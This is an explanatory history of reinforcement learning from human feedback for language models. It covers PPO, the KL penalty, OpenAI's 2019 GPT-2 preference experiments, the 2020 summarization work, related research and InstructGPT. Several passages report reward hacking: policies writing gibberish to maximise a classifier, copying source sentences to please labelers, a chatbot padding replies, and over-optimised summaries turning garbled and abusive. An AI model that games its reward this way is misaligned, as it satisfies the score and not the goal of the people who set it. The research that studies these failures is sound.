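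A2C makes no special provision for this, and TRPO needs a fairly complicated calculation to limit its updates. PPO, which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published a month after the 2017 preferences paper, gets a similar effect by changing what the algorithm tries to maximize. For each token it takes the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the policy wrote the text, and maximizes

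$$\min\big(\text{ratio} \times A,\;\; \text{clip}(\text{ratio},\, 0.8,\, 1.2) \times A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the result was than the critic expected. The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8.

Suppose the policy wrote a token that had a probability of 10%, and the result was better than expected. Raising the probability improves the objective up to 12%, but going higher brings no further gain until the algorithm has new texts to learn from. After a bad result, lowering the probability stops improving the objective at 8%. Because each step is small, the researchers could go over every batch of texts four times before having the policy write new ones. They used batches of 1,024 texts for the style tasks, so 2 million texts took nearly 2,000 rounds.

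Clipping removes the incentive to move too far but does not prevent it, because an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for its training software, advises users to check that the ratio stays near 1, and treats values such as 2 or 0.1 as a sign of drastic updates. When Hugging Face rebuilt OpenAI's system with a different version of Adam, the standard routine that adjusts a network's weights, the largest ratio was 1.81 after only two rounds, compared with 1.23 in the original code.

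Ziegler and colleagues do not say why they chose PPO. This change is less fundamental than the others, because the policy only needs a reward to train on and the 2017 system would have worked with any suitable algorithm.

### The KL penalty

PPO limits each step, but 2,000 small steps can still take the policy a long way from GPT-2. The KL penalty limits the total distance. The policy trains on this reward instead of the reward model's score alone:

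$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text and $r$ is the reward model's score. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes this text, $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the pretrained model does, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the policy is about 400 times as likely as the pretrained model to write a text, the logarithm of the ratio is about 6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.6, so a text with a score of 1.5 gets a reward of 0.9. A plainer text that scores 1.2 and that both models are equally likely to write has no penalty, so its reward is 1.2. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which here is the average of the logarithm over the policy's own texts.

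Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 to fine-tune a model that writes melodies. They gave three purposes for it:

- **Variety.** The penalty works as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices varied. This follows from the formula, because subtracting $\beta \log \pi$ pays the policy for texts to which it gives a low probability, so it does badly if it writes the same thing every time.
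- **Staying where the reward model is valid.** The reward model has learned only from the kinds of text that labelers saw. Its scores for very different text may be meaningless, and the penalty discourages the policy from going there.
- **Coherence and topic.** In the style tasks, the instructions told labelers to choose the happiest or most descriptive continuation. The researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and related to the passage, so it was part of the definition of the task.

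Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using the sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy wrote the same gibberish after every passage, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". When they added only an entropy bonus, the gibberish varied a little more. Both policies reached an average score of about 8, which means the classifier rated their text as almost certainly positive. The entropy bonus failed because it covers only the $\log \pi$ part of the formula. The $\log \rho$ part keeps the writing English by rewarding text to which GPT-2 assigns high probability.

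The penalty also makes it possible to calculate the best policy for a given reward:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the pretrained model's probability of writing each text by a factor that grows with the text's score. Suppose GPT-2 is equally likely to write two texts, and one scores 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, which the researchers used for news summaries, the best policy writes the higher-scoring text 2.7 times as often. With $\beta = 0.03$, their value for Reddit posts, it writes that text 28 times as often. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy comes to write only the highest-scoring text it can find, and when $\beta$ is very large, it stays almost the same as GPT-2. In the tests with the sentiment classifier, the researchers' policy was well short of the estimated best possible reward after 2 million texts, but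 longer training closed most of the gap.

For the style tasks, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" set a target KL divergence from GPT-2, 10 for the sentiment task and 6 for the descriptive one, and automatically adjusted $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, to reach it. Two runs with the same fixed $\beta$ could end up at quite different distances from GPT-2, which made them hard to compare. When the divergence is too high, $\beta$ rises by at most 2% at a time, and when it is too low, $\beta$ falls. A divergence of 10 over 24 tokens is about 0.42 per token, so the policy is typically about one and a half times as likely as GPT-2 to write each token it chooses.

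In the released code, the penalty applies to each token but the score is added only at the last one, so the policy gets feedback on each unusual token but only one judgment of the whole text. Hugging Face gives the example of a three-token continuation, ", he would", whose tokens have changed in log probability by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64 since training began. If $\beta$ is 0.15 and the reward model's score is 0.4, the rewards are about 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30. The first two tokens have become less likely than under GPT-2, so they get small positive rewards. The last has become more likely, so about 0.10 is subtracted from the score. (Hugging Face prints the penalty with a plus sign, but the 2019 paper subtracts it.)

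The 2017 system had nothing like the KL penalty used for text, and one would not have helped, because its starting policy moved at random and there was no reason to stay close to it. Only fresh labels kept the Atari agents from exploiting the reward model, as the 2018 test with a frozen reward model had shown. For text, the penalty gives some protection even without new labels, so it is more reasonable to collect all the labels in advance.

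Developers later simplified the KL penalty. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, current practice is a small, fixed $\beta$, and many methods for training reasoning models on answers that a program can check omit the penalty.

### When labelers gave their answers

In the online version, the researchers decided in advance how many labels they wanted by each point in training. If $N_0$ is the number of labels before training starts, $N$ is the final number and $f$ is the fraction of training completed, the number due is

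$$N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - (1 - f)^2\right)$$

Halfway through a run, $(1 - f)^2$ is a quarter, so three quarters of the labels that remained to be collected at the start are due. If the researchers had begun with 20,000 labels and planned for 60,000 in total, they would have needed 50,000 by then. The formula looks quite different from the 2017 schedule for Atari, but the result is close. Under the 2017 schedule, the labelling rate halved after 5 million frames, and about 75% of the labels to be collected after the start were also due halfway through a run of 50 million frames.

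The 2019 system kept to its labeling schedule more strictly. In 2017 the agent kept training even when contractors fell behind, but in 2019 training stopped whenever there were fewer labels than planned. To keep these pauses short, the software always had at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers, since answers typically took about 30 minutes to come back, according to OpenAI.

The researchers trained the reward model before policy training began and retrained it 19 times during policy training. Each time, they restarted from the pretrained model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. The 2017 Atari reward models had instead trained continuously on the latest 3,000 comparisons. Restarting was practical because there were so few labels.

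Running labeling, reward training and policy training together made the software complicated, and a bug in any part could stop everything. Ziegler and colleagues often had to switch a run to the offline version to find a bug. They planned to use a compromise between the two in future, in which labelers judge a large batch of texts, the policy trains against a fixed reward model, and labelers then judge a batch from the new policy.

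### How writing differs from playing a game

Some differences between the two systems come from the tasks. In Atari, the agent moves the joystick and the game produces a new screen according to rules the agent doesn't know. When a language model adds a token, the text only gets longer, until it is complete and the reward model scores it. Lambert therefore describes RLHF on language models as a less open-ended problem than standard reinforcement learning. A conversation would be more like a game, because the other person replies, but none of the four tasks in 2019 was a conversation.

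Text generation has no environment that responds, so engineers can generate any number of texts from the same prompt. The four texts in a 2019 comparison therefore always continued the same prompt, whereas the two clips in a 2017 comparison usually started from different states. Labelers in 2019 also judged the complete output, while a 2017 clip showed only a second or two of a long run and not what happened next.

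Labelers can also see every action the policy takes when it writes text, which they couldn't in the simulated robot tasks. The standard versions of those tasks penalize large torques, the turning forces at the joints, but the 2017 researchers removed that penalty because torques are invisible on video. With text, labelers still can't tell at a glance whether a statement is true, and for a summary they have to check it against the article.

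The policy is also competent before it gets any feedback. The 2017 agents could begin with random moves, but a random policy would almost never produce readable text, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{113}$ continuations of 24 tokens, and almost all are nonsense. GPT-2 already writes readable sentences, some of them happy or descriptive, so training only has to make those more common. The drawback is that a text GPT-2 would almost never write stays very rare unless its score is high enough to make up for that, which follows from the formula for the best policy.

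Finally, labelers have to read text, which takes longer than watching clips. The 2017 contractors compared two clips in a few seconds and judged under 1% of the agents' behaviour. In the 2019 style tasks, 5,000 comparisons of four texts covered 20,000 texts, or 1% as many as the policy wrote in training. For summaries, 60,000 comparisons covered up to 240,000 texts, or 12%. A summary comparison could run to 800 tokens, roughly 600 words, which takes more than two minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At that rate, reading everything for 60,000 comparisons would take about 2,400 hours, while an Atari game took about five hours of labour. Labelers could save most of that time by skimming, whereas contractors watching two-second clips had little reason to rush.

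## What did the first experiments on text find?

On all four tasks, labelers preferred GPT-2's output after preference training to its output before. The researchers were satisfied with the results on the two style tasks but not on the two summarization tasks, because the model had learned to copy sentences from the source, and labelers preferred these copies to summaries that people had written.

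Other groups had also begun to train text systems on human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2018 translation study by Julia Kreutzer's group and a study of news summaries by Böhm and colleagues that appeared at about the same time as their own. Ziegler's GPT-2 experiments covered more tasks than these two studies, on a larger scale. Lambert finds many similarities between the GPT-2 experiments and current RLHF work, though developers now evaluate their models on different tasks.

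The researchers compared models mainly by majority vote. Two models each wrote text for 1,024 passages from a test set, and three labelers each chose the text they preferred for every passage. The labelers came from Scale AI, which had also provided the labelers for the training data, so a high score shows that the policy had learned to please them. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it can't show whether the labelers' choices reflect what matters in a text.

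### A test with a known reward

The test that used a sentiment classifier in place of people gave results much like those of the 2017 synthetic tests. With 20,000 to 60,000 synthetic comparisons, the small version of GPT-2 did nearly as well as it did when trained directly on the classifier's score. The researchers ran each setting with five random seeds, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run, and held every policy at about the same KL divergence from the starting model. They could not afford to repeat the human-label experiments this way.

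Early in training, the policy sometimes improved faster with the learned reward than with the true one. Christiano and colleagues had attributed a similar result on robots to better reward shaping, but that explanation hardly applies when only the finished text gets a score, and the 2019 paper doesn't offer another.

### Happy and descriptive prose

The style tasks needed far fewer labels. The researchers trained a policy offline on 5,000 human comparisons, and the table shows how often labelers preferred its text to that of four other policies.

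| Opponent | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before preference training | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on the sentiment classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Policy trained offline on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| Policy trained online on 5,000 comparisons | 50% | 48% |

Using four times as many labels made almost no difference, nor did collecting labels during training. For sentiment, 2,500 comparisons were enough. The policy trained to write descriptive text did badly with 2,500. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to chance in the reinforcement learning, but they had no repeat runs to check this.

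In the human experiments 5,000 choices were enough, while the synthetic test had needed at least 20,000, but the two tests set different standards. In the synthetic test the policy had to come close to the highest score that direct training could reach, while in the human test it only had to write text that labelers liked better than GPT-2's. The human experiments also used a model six times as large. The researchers point to a 2017 study by Alec Radford and colleagues, which found that a network trained only to generate text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. If GPT-2 already represented the difference between happy and unhappy text, a few thousand choices only had to teach it which kind people wanted.

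Judges preferred the policy trained on human labels to the classifier policy 77% of the time, which is the most direct evidence in the paper that human labels can work better than a reward computed by a program. Labelers were told to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood of the events. But the classifier was a small network trained on product reviews, which made it a weak baseline for fiction, and the judges were similar to the people whose choices had trained the preferred policy.

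One published example begins with three people walking up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The starting model continues with ordinary dialogue, such as a request to speak to an officer. After sentiment training, a policeman smiles in all three samples shown, once with twinkling eyes. Three samples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the policy had found a simple and reliable way to make a scene happy.

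### Summaries that beat the human ones

For summarization, the researchers used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which come with human-written summaries, and Reddit posts whose authors had added a "TL;DR" summary of their own. The main policy trained online on 60,000 comparisons per dataset and never saw these reference summaries. The researchers compared it with several other sources of summaries:

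- **Supervised model:** GPT-2 after ordinary next-token training on the reference summaries.
- **Combined model:** the supervised model after further training on 60,000 human comparisons.
- **Lead-3:** the first three sentences of the source, with no model involved. News articles usually open with the main points, which makes this a strong baseline.

The main policy won these shares of passages:

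| Opponent | Reddit TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Combined model | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

In the last row, labelers liked lead-3, a program that simply copied the opening of the text, even better than the language model. Lead-3 also beat the human-written summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The first four rows therefore don't establish that a 2019 language model summarised better than people did.

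The models ranked differently on ROUGE, the word-overlap score. On both datasets, the combined model scored higher than the supervised model, which scored higher than the main policy. On news articles, their average scores were 31.6, 31.1 and 28.7, respectively. Lead-3 also scored 31.6, so it did very well on both measures without any training.

More labels did not help consistently either. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 15,000 on 79% of passages but lost to the one trained on 30,000, winning 40%. On news articles, it beat the 30,000-label policy and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label one. Ziegler and colleagues report significant gains from more data on both datasets, but their ROUGE scores show this only for Reddit. On news, the 15,000-label policy had the highest average score of the three.

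### What the policy had learned to copy

The main policy mostly copied sentences from the source. The first two columns of the table give the share of summary sentences that appear word for word in the source, calculated from OpenAI's published novelty figures. The other two columns give the number of summaries out of 30 that were accurate, meaning they made only statements the source supports. The researchers judged accuracy themselves.

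| Source of summaries | Copied, Reddit | Copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 1% | 3% | not judged | not judged |
| Starting model | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 |
| Combined model | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |
| Main policy (60,000 comparisons) | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |

The models that wrote their own sentences often got facts wrong, swapping names or merging several sentences into one that was no longer true. Sentences copied whole from an article usually stay true. The counts put the main policy's accuracy at 87% and 97% on the two datasets, although the paper's text gives 90% and 95%. With only 30 summaries per dataset, a difference of a few points means little, but the gap between 26 and 11 accurate summaries is too large to be chance.

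The policy sometimes skipped the opening of a text and copied from further down. On news articles, its summary began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only about 1% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit the figure was 28%, and almost zero for posts that began with "hi", "hey" or a similar word. The starting model also skipped such openings, so the researchers could not show that the reward model had learned what belongs in a summary, or anything else beyond rewarding copied text.

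OpenAI gives two explanations for the copying, which may both be true. The simpler one is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The labelers had written instructions to reject summaries that included information not found in the source, but none that discouraged copying. The starting model sometimes copied, labelers chose those summaries because they were accurate, and training made copying more common.

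This doesn't explain why labelers preferred copies to the human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the main message. OpenAI suggests that labelers were taking a shortcut. Checking a paraphrase means reading and thinking about the article, whereas anyone can spot a copied sentence in a few seconds, so a labeler who wants to work fast can pick whichever summary is copied. The reward model then learns to predict these choices, and the policy learns to copy.

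The news instructions may have encouraged labelers to prefer copied text. They listed quotations that don't appear verbatim in the article as a fault, so labelers had to search the article for exact wording anyway. The paper doesn't raise this possibility, and it can't fully explain the preference, because labelers also preferred copies in the Reddit task, where the instructions had no such rule.

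The summary labelers could see what they were judging, unlike the evaluators of the grasping robot. If OpenAI is right, the labelers applied a different standard from the one the researchers intended.

### Labels before training or during it

Collecting every comparison at the start had failed in 2017, but on the 2019 style tasks it worked as well as collecting them throughout training. The KL penalty probably explains part of the difference.

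Summarization appeared to need online labels. The online policy beat the offline one on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. The paper gives the Reddit result as 71% in its introduction and 64% in its table of human evaluations. The table's figure is the better one to use because the paper explains there how the researchers obtained it. On ROUGE, the online policy led by about three points on news articles and by almost nothing on Reddit posts.

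One plausible reason is that the summarization policies moved further from the reward model's training data. The starting model copied 4% to 8% of its sentences, and the final online policy copied 71% to 98%. An offline reward model learns from the starting model's summaries, so its training data would have included few of the copied sentences that labelers turned out to like most.

Ziegler and colleagues warn that the online advantage may be largely noise. With 1,024 passages, the choice of passages could shift the result by only a point or two, so 64% is a real difference between those two policies. But each policy came from a single training run, and two runs with identical settings can differ considerably. In the same table, 60,000 Reddit labels lost to 30,000 by 40% to 60%, a swing almost as large in an unexpected direction. Both datasets favoured online labels by a similar margin, which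 is some evidence that the advantage is real, though much weaker than the repeated runs of the 2017 ablations.

The comparison was also not quite a fair test of offline labels. The researchers had expected online collection to be crucial, so they collected even the offline labels through the system built for quick answers, which made it harder to check labelers' work.

### How often people agreed

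To measure label quality, the researchers gave 5% of the questions to five labelers each. They later sampled 100 of these questions for each of two tasks, using only texts from the starting model, and two of the authors answered each one. The table shows how often two people picked the same text out of four.

| Who is choosing | Sentiment | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
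| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers. The table gives them as the agreement between pairs of labelers, and it is more reliable because it separates the groups and includes margins of error.

Even the researchers who designed the tasks, and who were trying to be consistent, disagreed on nearly four questions in ten, so much of the disagreement comes from the questions themselves. One summary may be accurate but miss the point, while another covers everything but gets a name wrong, and nobody had settled which fault is worse. The four texts were also often very similar, because a single model had written them all.

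The labelers were noisier than the authors, and they seem to have been noisy in different ways on the two tasks. On sentiment, labelers agreed with the authors at least as often as with one another, as would happen if they shared the authors' standard but applied it carelessly. On Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another more than with the authors, as would happen if they shared a standard that the authors did not. The Reddit pattern fits the copying result, but the gap is only eight points and the margins are wide, so it is weak evidence at most.

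### Lessons the researchers drew

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the quality of the labels had limited their results, and that collecting labels online, during training, had made the problem worse. By the time Scale's checks identified a bad labeler, some of that person's answers could already have been used to train the reward model, and a general drop in quality often went unnoticed until the training run was over. They planned to collect labels in batches in future, which would leave time for checking. They cited a 2016 dialogue study by Jiwei Li and colleagues, in which batched and online training worked about equally well in simulations.

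They also wanted to ask questions with clearer answers, such as what is wrong with a summary or how to correct it, instead of which summary is best. Two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that each has pointed out a real one, which makes it easier to tell a careful labeler from a careless one. More labels of the same kind would average out random errors but not remove these practical difficulties.

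The work also showed how literally a policy follows its reward. A coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the policy learned to write fluent text of this kind after any opening.

### The 2020 summarization project

Nisan Stiennon, co-first author of the 2019 paper, was first author of its sequel, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The sequel kept the reward model, PPO and the KL penalty, but changed most of what the 2019 team had blamed for its poor summaries.

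According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the 2019 labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average. For the new project, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they no longer earned more by skimming. The researchers trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held one-on-one video calls with them. They collected the labels in batches and tracked how often the contractors' choices matched their own.

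The questions also became simpler. People chose between two summaries instead of four, but they were still making comparisons. Asking people to describe faults, an idea from 2019, was still on OpenAI's list of things to explore.

In 2020, labelers and researchers agreed 77% of the time, when random choices would have agreed 50% of the time. The 2019 figure for Reddit summaries was 38%, when random agreement was 25%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, that is a rise from about 0.17 to about 0.54. The 2019 researchers agreed with one another at 0.48 on the same scale. The comparison between years is rough, because some pairs of summaries are much easier to tell apart than others, but the improvement is large.

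The finished dataset had 64,832 comparisons, each between two options. The 2019 team had 60,000 labels on the same kind of Reddit posts, but each label covered four options, so the finished dataset had about a third as many pairwise results.

The policy also had a better starting point. The team first trained GPT-style models on the posters' own summaries with supervised learning, then trained them to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised model. The combined model from 2019 had also started from supervised training, and it copied far less than that year's main policy.

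Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large with only supervised training, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback reached about 70%, though part of this came from length, since labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models had learned to write up to the limit. After the researchers corrected for length, the 70% fell to 65%.

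The 2020 work also helps to explain the copying. Its better-trained labelers rated methods that extract sentences poorly on Reddit posts, so the 97% that lead-3 had scored there against the posters' summaries reflects the 2019 labelers more than the quality of the summaries. On news articles, however, the new labelers still preferred lead-3 to the human-written references. Carelessness therefore doesn't fully explain why the 2019 labelers favoured the opening sentences of news stories. Part of the problem was that the human summaries in the news dataset are easy to beat. The 2020 team trained mainly on Reddit posts, which it considered the harder test, and found that the resulting policies summarised news well without further training.

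It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the labels, because the team changed the labelers, the model size and the starting point at once. OpenAI attributes some of the improvement to the larger models. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. Labelers gave the summaries a perfect overall score on a seven-point scale only 45% of the time, and some summaries were still inaccurate. A 2024 reproduction by Hugging Face found the same pattern of gains with model size, so the result is unlikely to have depended on anything specific to OpenAI's software.

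The team also tested how hard a policy can train against a fixed reward model before the model's scores stop tracking quality. They weakened the KL penalty step by step and had labelers judge the summaries at each setting. Quality rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The best summaries scored around the 99th percentile of the human-written ones, and beyond that point the summaries became much worse. One example was a post by a 28-year-old who wonders whether he is too old to start gymnastics. A moderately trained policy summarised it sensibly, but the summary from the policy that had trained hardest began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and then became abusive.

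## Did text need the reinforcement-learning method that came from control?

OpenAI worked on Atari games and simulated robots before it turned to text, but other researchers were already training translation, dialogue and summarization systems on people's judgments. Some of them used no comparisons, and some used no reward model. In 2023 a group at Stanford kept the comparison formula and dropped reinforcement learning. Developers working with text could therefore drop almost any single part of the 2017 method, though which parts they can drop depends on the kind of feedback they have.

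### Ratings of translations

A month after the Atari and robot paper appeared, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained a translation system with A2C, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari. They wanted systems to learn from ratings because ratings cost less to collect than new translations. A bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than a translator can write one, and Facebook already let its users give machine translations one to five stars.

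The system translated a sentence, received one score, and never saw a correct translation. A program simulated the human raters by calculating each translation's BLEU score, rounding it to a few levels, shifting it to imitate harsh or generous people, and adding random noise. The researchers estimated the size of the noise from crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations, in which a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get 20 from one person and 80 from another.

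With undistorted scores, one pass through the training sentences raised the average sentence score by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese. Noise comparable to that of human raters cut these gains by about 30%. Harsh or generous scoring did little damage unless it was extremely harsh, and the system still gained at least a point when every score was either 0 or 1. On talks the system had not seen, the advantage over ordinary training on correct translations was less clear. Feedback gained 1.8 points for German and 0.9 for Chinese, while ordinary training gained 1.5 and 1.2.

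The choice of algorithm mattered. Nguyen and colleagues first tried a critic that estimates the value of every possible next word, but could not get reasonable results. Such a critic gets little feedback because the score arrives only after the last word, and it tends to overestimate the value of words that the policy rarely picks from a vocabulary of 50,000. The critic in A2C has the easier task of predicting the final score from the translation so far. OpenAI's 2019 system used the same kind of critic.

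This experiment had no reward model, because the simulated rater could score every translation. Christiano and colleagues had ruled out having real people score every output as too expensive. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) did use real people, even though an earlier attempt to learn from 148,000 star ratings of translated product titles had failed, apparently because the ratings were too unreliable.

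This time, 16 students rated 800 English translations of German sentences on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between the same translations in pairs. Agreement between participants, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for ratings. Adjusting for each person's habit of scoring high or low, which is not possible with comparisons, raised the figure for ratings to 0.28. People agreed with their own earlier answers somewhat more often when comparing than when rating, but with 30 participants the difference could be due to chance.

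Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of answer. For the comparisons they used the Bradley-Terry formula, following the 2017 paper, and for the ratings they trained the model to predict the rating itself. They put each reward model to work on a translation system that started with a BLEU score of 27.0:

| What the system learned from | BLEU |
|---|---|
| The 800 logged ratings directly, without a reward model | 27.5 |
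| A reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 |
| A reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |

The reward model helped because it could score translations that nobody had rated. Comparisons did not help more than ratings. Besides the 800 translations, the researchers trained the reward models on 90,000 others with automatic scores to prevent memorizing. These made up most of the training data, so the gains are less impressive than they would be from 800 translations alone.

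Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons in 2019 because people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently when giving a number. The Heidelberg researchers used a scale with only five levels, adjusted for each student's rating habits and averaged the ratings across students, which may be why ratings worked well for them.

This study used REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method. The system writes several translations, and the algorithm makes each one more probable in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a running average. REINFORCE has no critic and no clipping, so learning from human judgments of text evidently didn't require PPO, at least for small improvements to a system that already translated well. The researchers also lowered the system's temperature to keep it from writing translations unlike those the reward model had learned from. Ziegler and colleagues introduced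 the KL penalty partly for the same reason.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) goes too far in complaining that nobody had evaluated the reliability of the comparisons in OpenAI's text work. Ziegler and colleagues had published how often their labelers agreed, though they had not tested comparisons against ratings as carefully as the Heidelberg group had.

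### Dialogue and summaries

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, doubted that people would press buttons often enough to train a chatbot, and gave the 2017 Atari work as an example of feedback by button. Instead they looked for signs of approval in what people typed. Visitors to a website chatted with more than 40 dialogue models, and the researchers saved 14,232 pairs of user message and reply. Their reward functions measured signs such as positive sentiment, the length of the conversation and the number of times the user typed "ha". The chatbot learned from the saved conversations using a relative of DQN, without trying out replies during training.

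They compared versions of the chatbot with and without a KL penalty for diverging from the pretrained model. Mechanical Turk workers then talked to each version and rated it on five seven-point scales. The versions with the penalty averaged 14.0 to 14.7 points in total, and those without it averaged 10.6 to 11.9. Without the penalty, the chatbot exploited its reward by asking a question in every turn and filling each reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases like "where did you say to me?".

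The chatbot that learned only from users' sentiment scored 15.4, while the one that learned only from their up and down votes scored 13.0. The margins of error overlap, and votes were scarce. In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues report that people reacted more warmly to their chatbots than to the pretrained model but did not rate their quality higher. The study is good evidence for the KL penalty, but it does little to show that signals such as sentiment and votes can stand in for people's judgment of quality.

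*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) came out in the same month as the GPT-2 experiments and is the work most similar to them. It first used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, each summary rated by five crowd workers, to check how well the usual automatic scores pick out good summaries. More than half of the summaries that did well on ROUGE and similar scores were not rated good by people.

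They then trained a reward model that took only the article and the summary as input, with no human-written reference. It used BERT, a pretrained network for representing text, as a fixed first stage and trained a small network on top. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at about 0.5, while none of the automatic scores exceeded 0.33. A Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of summaries worked slightly better than predicting the ratings, the reverse of what Kreutzer's group at Heidelberg had found. But Böhm and colleagues derived their pairs from the ratings, while Kreutzer's group had asked people for ratings and comparisons separately.

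In a test on 30 articles, a system that picks sentences from the article, trained with the learned reward, got an average rating of 2.52 out of 3 from five readers. Two strong earlier systems got 2.27 and 1.66, although the lower-rated one had the highest ROUGE score of the three. A second test, on 20 articles, compared two versions of a system that picks sentences and then rephrases them, with only the reward changed. Readers rated the version with the learned reward higher on 75% of the articles and the version with ROUGE higher on 15%. The sentence-picking system in the first test also received a hand-written bonus for choosing any of the first three sentences.

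### What OpenAI added

Four groups had thus come close to the 2019 system, each with some of its parts.

| Work | Feedback | Learned reward model | What kept the output sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Simulated ratings during training | No | A well-trained translator as the starting point |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Ratings or comparisons of 800 translations | Yes | Low temperature |
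| Jaques and colleagues | Signals in 14,232 chat exchanges | No | KL penalty |
| Böhm and colleagues | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | Yes | The policy could only choose sentences from the article |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Up to 60,000 four-way comparisons per dataset | Yes | KL penalty |

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that Böhm's group had studied the reward function and policy for news summaries in more detail, while their own group wanted to explore human feedback more generally and with more computing power. They collected far more labels, tested whether collecting them during training helped, and started both the reward model and the policy from the same large pretrained model. The other groups had trained modest-sized recurrent networks or, in Böhm's case, left the pretrained network unchanged.

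Of these additions, only collecting labels during training came from the control experiments, and the mixed results of 2019 made it the least certain to help. Any group that started from translation could also have had large pretrained models and bigger labeling budgets. Some researchers were already looking for ways to avoid reinforcement learning. Ziegler's paper cites 2019 dialogue work by Yi and colleagues, who learned rewards from people but smoothed the rewards so that they could use ordinary supervised training.

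### The recipe of 2022

The form of the method that spread most widely is InstructGPT, which OpenAI's Alignment team, the former Reflection team, built out of GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Labelers write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and engineers train GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Labelers rank several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and engineers train a reward model on the rankings.
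3. PPO trains the model from step 1 to score well on the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts for which nobody supplies labels.

Customers had typed most of the prompts into OpenAI's interface. Nearly half were requests for a piece of writing and only 4% were for a summary, so the tasks covered a far broader range than those of 2019 and 2020.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard language tests. The team greatly reduced this decline by mixing in ordinary next-token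 training on the pretraining text, which, like the KL penalty, helped the policy retain what it had learned.

Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, by way of the summarization work, but it differed from the original in several ways. Most of the comparisons were of answers from models trained only on demonstrations, with a minority from policies already trained by PPO, so labeling no longer ran alongside training. Training now began with demonstrations, which the 2018 Atari team had added to help agents explore hard games.

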